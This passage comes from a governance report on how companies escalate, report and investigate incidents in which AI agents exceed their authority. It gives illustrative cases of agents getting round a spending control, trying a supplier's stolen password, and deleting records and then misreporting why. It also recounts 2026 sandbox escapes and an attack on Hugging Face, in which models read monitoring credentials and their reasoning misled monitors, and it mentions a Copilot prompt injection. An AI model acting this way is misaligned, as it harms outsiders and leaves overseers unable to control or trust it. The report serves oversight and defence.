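Most large companies already escalate some AI incidents. In IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite*, the September 2026 survey mentioned earlier, 80% of the 3,221 executives, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, said an incident had reached their board or top executives.

The question combined boards with top executives, so the 80% would include a company whose technology chief heard about a data leak but told no director. The share of boards that heard about an incident could therefore be much lower.

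Of the organisations that escalated an incident, 40% changed their AI policy or framework in response. The others may have retrained staff or changed software instead, as Market Business News points out. More worryingly, there was little agreement on who answers for harm caused by agents, although 98% of respondents had assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. Only 17% gave the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer. About a third (32%) expected to need defined thresholds for escalating agents' decisions to people by 2027. IBM, which sponsored the survey, benefits if companies feel unprepared.

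### How to judge severity

In the first few hours after an incident, the company doesn't yet know the full harm, such as how much money was lost or what data was exposed, so it is hard to base the decision to tell the board on harm alone.

The company therefore also needs to estimate the harm that was possible. A rough method is to multiply the most an agent can do in one step by how often it acts and how long it would run before somebody checked. If an agent can pay up to $50,000 at a time, makes 40 payments a day and finance checks its work every five days, it could pay out $10 million before anyone notices. The estimate should use the agent's actual permissions, because the breach has shown that it doesn't keep to its written scope.

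The company has less time to respond when an agent's action could soon become hard to reverse. A regular supplier will usually refund a duplicate payment next week as readily as today, but money sent to a criminal may be gone within hours.

Harm to anyone outside the company should raise an incident's escalation level, even when the harm looks small. Customers and suppliers can't protect themselves from something they don't know about, and the company's own logs may not show the damage.

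A possible breach of the law should also raise an incident's level, even before anyone has confirmed the breach. Deadlines for notifying authorities may already be running, and directors' legal exposure grows if they learn of a violation and let it continue. The general counsel should judge whether a breach is possible, because the agent's owner has a reason to understate it.

If an agent gets round a control, the incident should be given a higher level even if it cost the company nothing, because the agent may get round other controls too.

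Letting the most serious factor set an incident's level is safer than scoring each factor and adding up the points. With a points total, an agent that enters a customer's network and leaves without touching anything would score nothing for harm done, and might rank below a botched batch of refunds. Where staff don't yet know the facts, they should assume the worst plausible answer until they do.

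### An illustrative scale

The scale below is an example for a company like the kitchen equipment maker. No law or standard prescribes these levels or times, and a bank or hospital might need shorter times.

| Level | What puts an event here | Who hears, and when |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A control stopped the agent, or staff reversed its action at once, and no outsider was at risk | The agent's owner, the same day. The committee sees only totals |
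| 2 | The agent acted outside its scope, but the harm was limited and reversible | The responsible executive and the security chief, within 24 hours. The committee reads a short account in its next regular report |
| 3 | The agent got round a control or tried to, may have broken the law, put outsiders at risk, or could have caused a material loss | The chief executive and general counsel, within four hours. The committee's chair, within 24 hours |
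| 4 | Serious harm is continuing or may be impossible to undo | The chief executive and general counsel, at once. The chairs of the board and the committee, within four hours. The full board, within 24 hours |

If an agent submits a $12,000 invoice and accepts the system's refusal, the event is level 1. If it responds to the refusal by splitting the invoice in two, it has tried to get round the control, and the event is level 3.

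The reporting deadlines run from when somebody first suspects a breach, because starting them at confirmation would give staff a reason to check slowly. Staff on duty need the authority to stop the agent before they call anyone. Somebody other than the agent's owner should assign the severity level, and lowering it should require a second person's agreement and a written reason.

The company's customer service agent is allowed to refund up to $50, but this limit appears only in its instructions. Over a weekend, it refunds $90 each to 60 customers who were due $50. The company loses $2,400 and no customer is worse off. The refund system blocks anything above $100, so the possible harm was also small, and the incident is level 2.

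The purchasing agent finds a supplier's password in an old email and tries to log in to the supplier's system to compare prices. The attempt fails because the system requires a code from a phone. This near miss is level 3 on this scale because the agent tried to enter another firm's system, which may be illegal. A company that escalated only losses would ignore it. Only the supplier's control stopped the agent, and the next supplier may not require a code.

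An agent assigned to remove duplicate files deletes the warranty records of 90,000 customers. The company would need those records to warn buyers about a dangerous product, and nobody knows whether the backup works. The event starts at level 4, so both chairs get a call that afternoon. Six hours later, engineers restore everything, and the general counsel and security chief lower the event to level 3. The chairs may feel that the call was unnecessary, but that is a much smaller problem than hearing the next day that the backup had failed.

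### Repeated near misses

The failed login is serious enough to report by itself, but a company may also have dozens of trivial near misses. In a separate June survey of 2,000 technology executives (IBM, 2026), organisations had an average of 54 agent incidents in the past year that needed human correction. Respondents classed 17% of these incidents as high severity, meaning they took more than four hours to contain. That is about nine a year, few enough for directors to read about each one.

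Time to contain is a poor threshold, though, because an agent can send money to a criminal in a second and leave nothing to contain. The average of 54 also excludes near misses that a control stopped without human help, which may be far more common.

Suppose the payment system now enforces the kitchen company's $10,000 limit and refuses 30 of the agent's payments in a month. Each refusal shows that the control works. If directors received 30 separate reports, they would soon stop reading them.

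But if they received none, they would not know how heavily the company depends on that control. A spending cap in software may stop every attempt, but a human reviewer or an AI monitor will miss some. If a control stops 99% of attempts and there are 30 attempts a month, the chance that at least one gets through is 26% in a month and 97% in a year. This assumes that the attempts are unrelated, and the chance could be higher if the agent changes its approach after each refusal.

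In the 2026 Boeing ruling, the court declined to treat reports as red flags when managers were already fixing the problems reported. This weakens the argument for keeping near misses out of board papers, which some lawyers may want to do to avoid creating a record of warnings.

**A trend report** reduces the 30 refusals to one line on a chart. It should show refusals per payment as well as the total. If refusals rise from 30 to 60 while payments rise from 10,000 to 40,000, the agent is exceeding its limit half as often per payment, but the control has to stop twice as many attempts. Directors should also ask about a sudden fall in refusals, since the agent may have found a way to pay that avoids the control.

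Trend reports are slow. The attack on Hugging Face came less than seven weeks after OpenAI's agents first reached the internet, so a quarterly report might have arrived too late.

**Escalating repeated incidents automatically** is faster. For example, near misses could move up one level if three with the same cause occur within 30 days, or if one recurs after somebody has marked the problem as fixed. The 30 refused payments would then go to the finance director and the security chief, who would have to correct the agent's instructions. If the refusals continued, the committee's chair would hear that the fix had failed, rather than hearing about the 30 individual refusals.

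Deciding which near misses have the same cause is difficult. A company that sorts them by department will miss a pattern that crosses departments. OpenAI's staff would have had a better chance of connecting their two sightings of the message board if they had sorted events by the control that the agents tested. The number of near misses that triggers escalation also has to reflect how many agents the company runs, because a company with 2,000 agents might have three similar near misses every day.

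**A direct line to the committee** helps when managers misclassify events or keep them quiet. Internal audit normally has one, but a security chief who reports to the technology chief may not. Even with a direct line, many people will hesitate to go over their manager's head. EqualAI recommends that directors hold confidential sessions on AI without management. If the committee also met privately with the heads of security and internal audit at every regular meeting, a private conversation would no longer look like an accusation.

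Companies should rely mainly on automatic escalation, since it doesn't depend on anyone being alert or brave. They still need trend reports to catch problems that grow too slowly to trigger the rule, and the direct line for cases where managers evade it.

### What the first report should contain

The first report should reach directors before anyone fully understands the incident, and it should be short enough to read on a phone. Three hours after the agent deleted the warranty records, it might read as follows:

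| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Known facts | At 14:10 the storage agent deleted 90,000 warranty records. Its permissions allowed this, but its task covered only duplicate files |
| Unknowns | We do not know whether last night's backup is complete or whether the agent deleted anything else. Next update at 19:00 |
| Whether the agent has stopped | Staff switched it off at 14:35 and revoked its keys at 15:20. Two other agents share its account and are still running |
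| Who may be harmed | Customers, if we have to recall a product before we recover the records |
| Legal deadlines | The general counsel is checking privacy law and contracts. If EU customers are affected, the deadline for telling a regulator may be 72 hours from discovery |

The entry about whether the agent has stopped needs particular care, because someone may have closed the program while its keys still work or another copy is running. In this example, a director should immediately ask why the other two agents are still running.

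The first report should leave out guesses about the cause, which are often wrong and hard to take back. Brown expects people to ask a board more about why the company allowed the system to act as it did than about how quickly the board responded. The second report should therefore include the agent's approved scope and the name of the person who approved it.

### What regular reports should track

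Few boards seem to get good regular information about AI. EqualAI cites a finding that only 6% of boards had established AI metrics for management's reports. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) reports that between 18% and 31% of directors, depending on the subject, rated the AI information they receive as good or excellent.

Corporate Board Member's *Beyond The Sandbox* advises directors to ask for a register that lists each agent's owner, risks, risk tier and capabilities. A large company's register may have thousands of entries, so the committee mainly needs to know how many agents are in use, how many have no owner, and how many were adopted by staff without approval. An agent whose owner has left the company should count as having no owner.

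Regular reports should also list exceptions, meaning extra permissions that somebody approved for a special purpose. If an engineer gives an agent access to payroll for a one-week project, that exception needs an end date, and the committee should know how many exceptions are past their end dates.

PwC suggests tracking the number of significant incidents that staff escalate to senior leaders and the percentage of resulting problems fixed on time. The percentage can hide a serious problem. If staff fix 38 of 40 problems on time, the rate is 95%, but one of the other two might let an agent change suppliers' bank details. The board's report should therefore describe each overdue fix on a high-risk agent, including its owner and how late it is.

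AICD advises boards to insist on reports without unnecessary technical language. How often boards need these reports depends on the company. Westpac, one of the Australian banks in AICD's guide, gives its board an AI update every quarter. PwC suggests asking managers about the most significant issue they have dealt with since the last meeting. An open question like this may bring up something the metrics don't cover.

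### Rehearsals

Brown, who advises financial companies on security at Microsoft, recommends AI-specific tabletop exercises, in which people talk through how they would handle an invented incident. The exercises would test the escalation triggers, the committee's decisions and whether the company has its documents ready. Brown warns that many boards rehearse the wrong event because they expect an AI incident to look like a cyberattack. In a cyberattack, the company has an intruder to shut out, but when its own agent exceeds its scope, the logs may look normal, the business may depend on the agent, and executives may disagree about whether anything has gone wrong.

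The exercise should therefore start with something ambiguous. Late on a Friday, when the committee's chair is on a flight, the organiser could show on-call staff a log entry for the failed login at the supplier and see whom they call. If the exercise opens with news that an agent has stolen customer data, staff don't have to decide whether to escalate.

A discussion can't show whether the company can stop an agent. KPMG suggests that boards ask whether management has tested its ways of overriding agents and shutting them down. The kitchen company could switch off its payments agent without warning, time how long the agent's keys keep working, and find out whether anyone still knows how to pay the suppliers by hand.

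## Who outside the company must be told, and by when?

No general law requires a company to tell outsiders that its AI agent exceeded its authorised scope. A duty to report usually depends on what the agent did, such as exposing customers' data or stopping a service. That duty comes from cybersecurity and privacy laws that apply whether a person or software caused the problem. A few newer laws are specific to AI but mostly cover the companies that build the most powerful models.

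| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | US listed companies | A cybersecurity incident that the company decides is material | Four business days after that decision | Investors, through a public filing |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Companies that decide how and why to use personal data | A security breach affecting personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible. People at high risk must hear without undue delay | The data protection authority, and the people at high risk |
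| EU NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, health and some manufacturing | A significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month after that notice | The national cyber response team or authority |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | A major technology incident | Four hours after classifying it as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware. Further reports follow | The firm's financial regulator |
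| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident, such as a death or serious damage to property | At most 15 days, 10 for a death and 2 for the gravest disruption | The national market surveillance authority |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
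| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if somebody may soon die or be seriously hurt | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour rule a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergency | An office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency |

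### When the company's own agent is the cause

The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" on or through a company's information systems that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information in them. An agent with a valid account can probably cause such an incident, because the SEC wrote when it adopted the rule in 2023 that an accidental occurrence is unauthorised even if nobody acted maliciously. It gave the accidental exposure of customer data as an example.

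The rest of the definition excludes some serious scope breaches. The kitchen company's payments agent exceeded its authority when it released $6.3 million without a manager's check, but it leaked no data, damaged no system and recorded almost every payment correctly. Item 1.05 probably doesn't cover that breach, regardless of the amount.

The definition may not cover an agent that breaks into another firm either, because it covers only the reporting company's own systems and information. A listed victim might therefore have to file while the company whose agent attacked it does not. Other rules may still require an announcement. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq expect listed companies to release material news promptly, and EU law requires listed companies to publish inside information as soon as possible.

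The SEC's deadline also starts later than most, because it runs from when the company decides the incident is material. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovery. Banking associations asked the SEC in 2025 to abolish Item 1.05, so a general counsel should check the current Form 8-K before relying on an older plan.

EU laws fit agents better. The GDPR covers accidental loss as well as disclosure, so the agent that deleted 90,000 warranty records might have caused a reportable breach even though no outsider saw them. DORA covers unplanned events that compromise a firm's systems and harm its data or services, and most scope breaches are unplanned. Financial firms follow DORA's reporting rules instead of NIS2's.

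### The AI-specific laws

Article 73 of the EU AI Act appears to be in force already. The online text of *Article 73* gives a start date of 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act in July through the "AI omnibus", *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), but the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the general start date did not change.

The start date did change for the rules on which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Providers have a duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems, but that category has no practical effect yet, so they probably have little to report under Article 73 until then. They can prepare using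 the draft guidance and template in the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

Article 55 has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. It sets no reporting deadline in days, but the EU's voluntary code of practice sets several, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code.

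California's law has a much higher threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
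- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

None of the summer's sandbox escapes met this threshold, according to Politico reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The fourth definition comes closest to fitting the OpenAI case, because agents got round the company's controls and read the credentials of its monitoring tool. But getting round a control is not always deception, and OpenAI could argue that stealing files from one company fell far short of a catastrophic risk.

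In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. The second change matters more because most intrusions cause too little harm for the law to cover them. Keeping a model in-house does not by itself avoid the law, since the reporting form already includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use of a model. The Next Web reported that the legislative session was nearly over and that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time.

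Directors of other companies will learn little from these reports because the public cannot obtain them through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). Members of the public can, however, submit incidents through the portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. It is unclear what consequences a report will have, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

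New York's deadline is shorter and harder to delay. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it did, so the developer can't gain time by postponing its conclusion. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

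Illinois will also require reports within 72 hours, to its emergency agency and its attorney general, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, says most of that law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A shorter deadline only helps if the law covers the incident, and New York's law might not cover another attack like the one on Hugging Face either. It uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion for catastrophic risk, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

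### Does EU law reach a model used only internally?

The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never for sale. Article 55 of the AI Act starts to apply when a provider places a model on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model's release, and the omnibus kept that exemption, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

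A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* has taken a broader view. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

This interpretation makes sense as policy, because an escaped model's victims suffer the same harm whether or not the model was on sale. The text offers less support for it, because a company places a model on the market by supplying it commercially, and a model that breaks out of a sandbox has not been supplied to anyone.

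The Commission has better arguments. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and the exemption for testing before release would not cover that model if OpenAI had already released it in the EU. The code of practice commits its signatories to report serious incidents throughout a model's life cycle, which supports reporting before release. The Act's preamble suggests that a provider's purely internal use of a model is exempt from the rules only if it does not affect people's rights and is not essential to a product or service for others.

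Until a court decides, a provider whose unreleased model reaches an outside system should assume that the AI Office expects to be told. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have assumed this. In The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, an official says that both told the Commission about their incidents before making them public.

### What an ordinary company owes

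A company that only uses agents currently has almost no AI-specific duty to report incidents. The three state laws apply to developers, and the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that buying an ordinary AI application does not automatically make a business a developer.

From December 2027, EU rules will require companies that use high-risk systems to tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents. An agent that screens job applicants will usually be high-risk, while one that only pays invoices will not. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system or sells it under its own name can also take on the provider's duties.

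The gap is widest for near misses. If the purchasing agent tries to log in with a supplier's password and fails, the kitchen company probably has nothing to report under any law in the table, and the supplier may never learn that somebody has its password. NIS2 lets organisations report near misses voluntarily without taking on extra obligations. US law has no general equivalent for AI agents.

### A worked timeline

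Suppose the kitchen company, listed in New York, has a 400-person Italian subsidiary that makes ovens and sells to customers across the EU. One of the group's agents sends lists of late orders to delivery firms. On Monday 1 March 2027, it uploads the wrong file to a public web page. The file contains data on 48,000 customers who applied to pay in instalments, including the Social Security numbers of 30,000 Americans and the bank details of 18,000 people in the EU.

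| Date and Italian time | Event | Effect on deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, 10:00 | The agent publishes the file | None, because nobody at the company knows |
| Wednesday 3 March, 16:00 | A security researcher emails the company | Staff must look into it promptly |
| Wednesday 3 March, 18:00 | Staff recognise the file and take it down | The GDPR and NIS2 periods start, as do 30-day limits in California and New York. The company must now assess materiality without unreasonable delay |
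| Thursday 4 March, 18:00 | | NIS2 early warning due, if the incident is significant |
| Saturday 6 March, 18:00 | The subsidiary files its EU notices | GDPR notice and fuller NIS2 notice due |
| Monday 8 March | The company decides that the incident is material | The SEC's four business days start |
| Friday 12 March | | Form 8-K due |
| Friday 2 April | | Last day to notify affected customers in California and New York |
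| Tuesday 6 April | | NIS2 final report due |

NIS2's list of sectors includes manufacturers of electrical equipment, a category that covers domestic appliances such as ovens. The company has a base in Italy, so it can normally deal with the Italian authority alone for its GDPR notice. A company with no establishment in the EU may have to notify the authority in every country where affected customers live.

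In the US, whether the company must notify anyone depends partly on what happened to the file while it was online. California's breach law applies when an unauthorised person acquires the data, while New York's also covers access without acquisition. The company therefore needs the web page's download log urgently. If more than 500 California residents are affected, the company must also send the state's attorney general a copy of the notice within 15 days of telling customers. Other states have their own definitions and deadlines, and a company with customers in all 50 will usually plan around the strictest.

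No AI-specific reporting law applies, because the company did not build the model and the agent was not doing high-risk work.

The board should already have authorised someone to send the first EU notices without its approval, and it should hear on Wednesday evening that this person is using that authority. A board meeting could use up much of the first 24 hours, and both EU laws let a company add details later.

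Whether the incident is material is a more suitable question for the board, although it can leave the decision to a committee or authorised officers. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Lost customers or lawsuits could make it material even if the immediate costs are small, so the company's $4 million threshold for accounting errors does not settle the question. The SEC has warned that postponing a committee's meeting beyond the normal time would be an unreasonable delay.

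If the company decides the incident is not material, it should record why, and revisit the decision if criminals start using the data. It can still announce the incident under Item 8.01, which covers other events. In 2024, SEC staff asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents the company has found to be material.

The board also has to decide when to tell customers. The company must tell those in the EU without undue delay, because the stolen bank details probably put them at high risk, while the American deadline is weeks away. It is better to tell everyone at the same time. Telling Italians on 5 March and Californians on 2 April might meet the deadlines, but the company would find it very hard to explain the delay to a Californian whose identity was stolen in between. The company should also stop directors and informed staff from trading its shares until the news is public, and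 have the investor announcement ready before it emails thousands of customers about the leak.

### How authorities reacted to the 2026 incidents

Because the incident-reporting laws did not clearly apply, American authorities used broader powers. In a letter to OpenAI on 3 August, 15 state attorneys general warned that the company might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They asked it to preserve evidence, protect whistleblowers and stop running the kind of test that led to the attack until it could show that it could do so safely.

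The letter is not a court order, but a company that destroys evidence after receiving such a letter can be sanctioned in later litigation. The letter's list of records is useful to other companies because it covers much more than the attack itself. It includes records of earlier unauthorised intrusions by any OpenAI model, complaints about missing safeguards, internal reviews, and anything about staff who knew of these matters, so a company that kept only the logs from the final week could not comply.

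Alabama went further on 24 August by issuing OpenAI a subpoena, which is compulsory. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) says the investigation will examine whether OpenAI violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*, the state wants records of safety protocols, the models' behaviour and all the damage caused.

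Consumer protection law fits the incident poorly because the direct victim was a business and no consumer had bought the research model. Alabama's case may depend on what OpenAI told the public about the safety of its products. Confident claims about AI controls on other companies' websites can also become evidence after an incident.

Punto Informatico reported that the European Commission's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, convened a panel of scientific experts on 9 October, and that the AI Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about safety, external evaluation and monitoring. The Commission now plans formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

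Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then not have to prove that either company reported late, which would be difficult because officials have said that both companies told them before telling the public. Fines can reach 3% of annual sales. The Commission's power to fine these providers began only on 2 August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, so the companies may dispute whether it can fine them for what happened in July.

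### Customers, insurers and injured third parties

Contracts often require notice sooner than the law does. A business customer may insist on being told about any security incident, sometimes even a suspected one, within 24 or 48 hours. If the company handles personal data for that customer, the GDPR separately requires it to tell the customer without undue delay, so that the customer can meet its own 72-hour deadline. A company should keep these periods in one list so that staff don't have to search every contract during an incident.

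The company should also notify its insurers early, because it can lose cover by giving notice late, even if it handled everything else well. Many cyber policies cover only claims or incidents reported during the policy period, and some exclude the fees of lawyers or investigators the insurer did not approve. One incident may fall under several policies. If criminals hijack the payments agent and steal money, the company may need to notify both its cyber and crime insurers, and also its directors' liability insurer if shareholders might sue.

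Few legal rules cover what a company owes another firm whose systems its agent has broken into. Breach laws generally put the duty to notify on the company that holds the data, which here is the victim, and no general US statute requires the agent's owner to warn the victim. Courts recognise a duty to limit further harm from a danger one has created, but mainly where people might be physically injured. Staying silent could still increase the company's liability if the damage continues.

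The company should warn the victim immediately anyway, and tell it when the intrusion happened, which accounts the agent used, any passwords it took and which systems it reached. The warning doesn't need to speculate about who was at fault, and the company's lawyers can keep that out without delaying the message. Hugging Face had already contained the attack by the time OpenAI warned it.

### Whether to disclose before the law requires it

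The best argument for early disclosure is that other people can act on it. A supplier can change its passwords, and other users of the same software can close the same gap. Early disclosure also lets a company explain its own incident before somebody else does. Hugging Face announced the intrusion five days before OpenAI admitted its role, and would have kept investigating regardless of what OpenAI said.

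Early disclosure may also help a company avoid prosecution in the US, where the Justice Department's enforcement policy can spare companies that voluntarily report a possible crime, cooperate and fix the problem. An agent's intrusion into another firm may or may not be a crime.

Lawyers who advise waiting also have good reasons. The first account of an incident is often wrong, and a false statement to investors can create liability that silence would not. OpenAI's first explanation of why its agents attacked was incomplete. An announcement can also show criminals a gap that the company hasn't closed and attract investigators. The attorneys general wrote to OpenAI 13 days after it disclosed its role, drawing mostly on press reports and the two companies' publications.

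Hugging Face's chief executive wants the law to require AI companies to publish what engineers asked their agents to do and what the agents did. This would be excessive for ordinary companies, since the records of an agent that handles invoices, for example, contain customers' details and suppliers' prices. The requirement is easier to justify when an agent has attacked outsiders, because the victims otherwise depend on the agent's owner to tell them what happened.

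Most arguments for waiting are about public announcements. They are much weaker against a private warning to people who may be harmed, or a confidential call to a regulator who will probably hear about the incident anyway. A company can do both within hours and delay a public announcement until it has closed the gap, unless a legal deadline comes first or the public needs the warning to protect itself.

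The public statement should include any earlier signs of the problem that staff noticed. OpenAI's July statements left these out, so its August report contained a second damaging story. A company that doesn't yet know when its staff first saw the problem can say that it is still finding out.

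## How should an incident be investigated, and how independent must the review be?

A company often needs an investigation to find out when its staff first noticed a problem. The investigation must also establish what the agent did, what the company had authorised, who gave the agent its access, and why people and controls did not detect the breach. No general US law prescribes how to investigate an incident involving an AI agent, so most of the method comes from computer security and aviation.

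A standard method of aviation investigation sorts causes into four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that led to it, poor supervision, and the organisation's practices. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) applies the same idea to agents. It traces a chain of causes through the agent's design, its circumstances (task, tools and information) and its errors in carrying out the task. A review that looks only at the agent's errors will blame the agent and leave the company with little to fix.

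### Preserving the evidence

Staff should stop the agent, then copy its records before repairing anything, because rebuilding a server or reinstalling the agent can wipe the logs. The research firm Forrester advises security teams to record the whole chain from the agent's goal to its effect on the outside world.

| Record | What it helps to establish | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, with every edit | What the company told the agent to do | The business unit and its engineers |
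| Model version and settings | Whether an update changed the agent's behaviour | The company and the model's provider |
| Tool calls and their results | What the agent did, and what it had read beforehand | The company and the tool's supplier |
| Approvals and exceptions | What the company had authorised, and who agreed to it | The agent's owner |
| Identity and access logs | Which account acted, who granted its access, and who else used it | The security team |
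| Alerts, complaints and emails | Who knew about the problem, and when | Security, customer service and other staff |

Model providers keep some of this evidence for only a limited time, if at all. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the provider normally stored nothing. A company with such an agreement needs to keep its own copies.

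A tool supplier's logs may show more about the tool's effects than the company's own logs do, as *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out. Investigators may also have to combine the logs of several agents if one continued another's work.

At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, although the faked calls were small tests. Investigators should therefore check an agent's logs against records it could not alter, such as a bank's payment records.

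Investigators should speak to people early. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. A review that collects only automated alerts might miss a customer's email that gave the first warning.

Investigators may also have trouble analysing the logs. When Hugging Face's responders tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked them because the material looked like hacking. They switched to a model they could run on their own machines. In *OpenAI and Hugging Face Security Incident*, Borah (2026) recommends arranging in advance for such a model, which also keeps sensitive data inside the company.

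### A case in which the agent "went rogue"

The kitchen company's storage agent, whose job was to remove duplicate files, deleted the warranty records of 90,000 customers. The IT manager wrote in a first email that the agent went rogue.

The investigator begins with a timeline of the agent's actions and compares it with the scope the company had approved. The agent removed the few duplicates it could find, then deleted the largest folder that nobody had opened for a year. Three weeks earlier, the IT manager had added a target of cutting storage by 20% to its instructions, and the agent probably deleted the folder because it could not meet that target by removing duplicates. Company policy required the data's owner to approve such a change, but nobody had asked them.

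The agent could delete the records because an engineer had given three agents the same key, which worked on every folder. Setting up separate keys would have taken another week, and the project was already late.

Nine days before the incident, the backup system raised an alert when the agent deleted 400 product manuals. A technician restored the manuals and closed the alert as an employee's mistake, because the log showed only the shared account's name.

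By this point, calling the agent "rogue" explains very little. The company can issue separate keys, block changes to an agent's instructions until the data's owner approves them, and require technicians to find out who deleted the files before closing an alert. It should also ask why a deadline mattered more than the access rules. An internal team is most likely to skip that question because the answer may involve its own bosses.

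A technician will be more honest about a closed alert if honesty is reasonably safe. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites an argument that AI incident reporting should follow aviation in separating reports from liability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a similar "blameless" approach. A company can't promise that nobody will face consequences, especially for hiding evidence, but it can leave decisions about discipline to people outside the investigation.

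### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

When staff question the storage agent the next day, it says it mistook the warranty records for old copies. But the log shows that this is wrong, because the agent never compared the records with any other files. The reasoning an agent writes while it works is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards, but that reasoning can also be misleading.

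Anthropic had to revise its own findings for this reason. In July 2026, it described break-ins by three Claude models during tests as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. The models had repeatedly written that the systems they attacked were part of a simulation, and the test instructions had wrongly stated that the models had no internet access.

In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had rerun parts of the transcripts, changing the evidence shown to the models. One model, Claude Mythos 5, behaved much the same when given stronger signs that the targets were real, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. It also acknowledged possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased, and that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs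 based only on what Claude said.

The same reasoning can mislead monitoring software. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. An investigator should therefore rely mainly on what the agent did, and test its explanation.

### When the cause is in the model

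Anthropic's experience also supports an objection to how the kitchen company's investigator worked. If investigators always stop at keys, approvals and alerts, they may overlook a model that is prone to harmful shortcuts. The kitchen company could fix all three and still have an agent that deletes files it was supposed to keep. The company cannot inspect the model's training or repair the model itself.

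Even the provider may not find the cause of an incident. Anthropic examined Mythos 5's training and could not identify a single root cause of the model's biased reasoning. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, the evaluator that helped to review the OpenAI case, wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. An ordinary customer is unlikely to get that much access.

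A 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows how little outsiders can learn from public information. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could list likely causes but could not tell whether the model had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and complied anyway.

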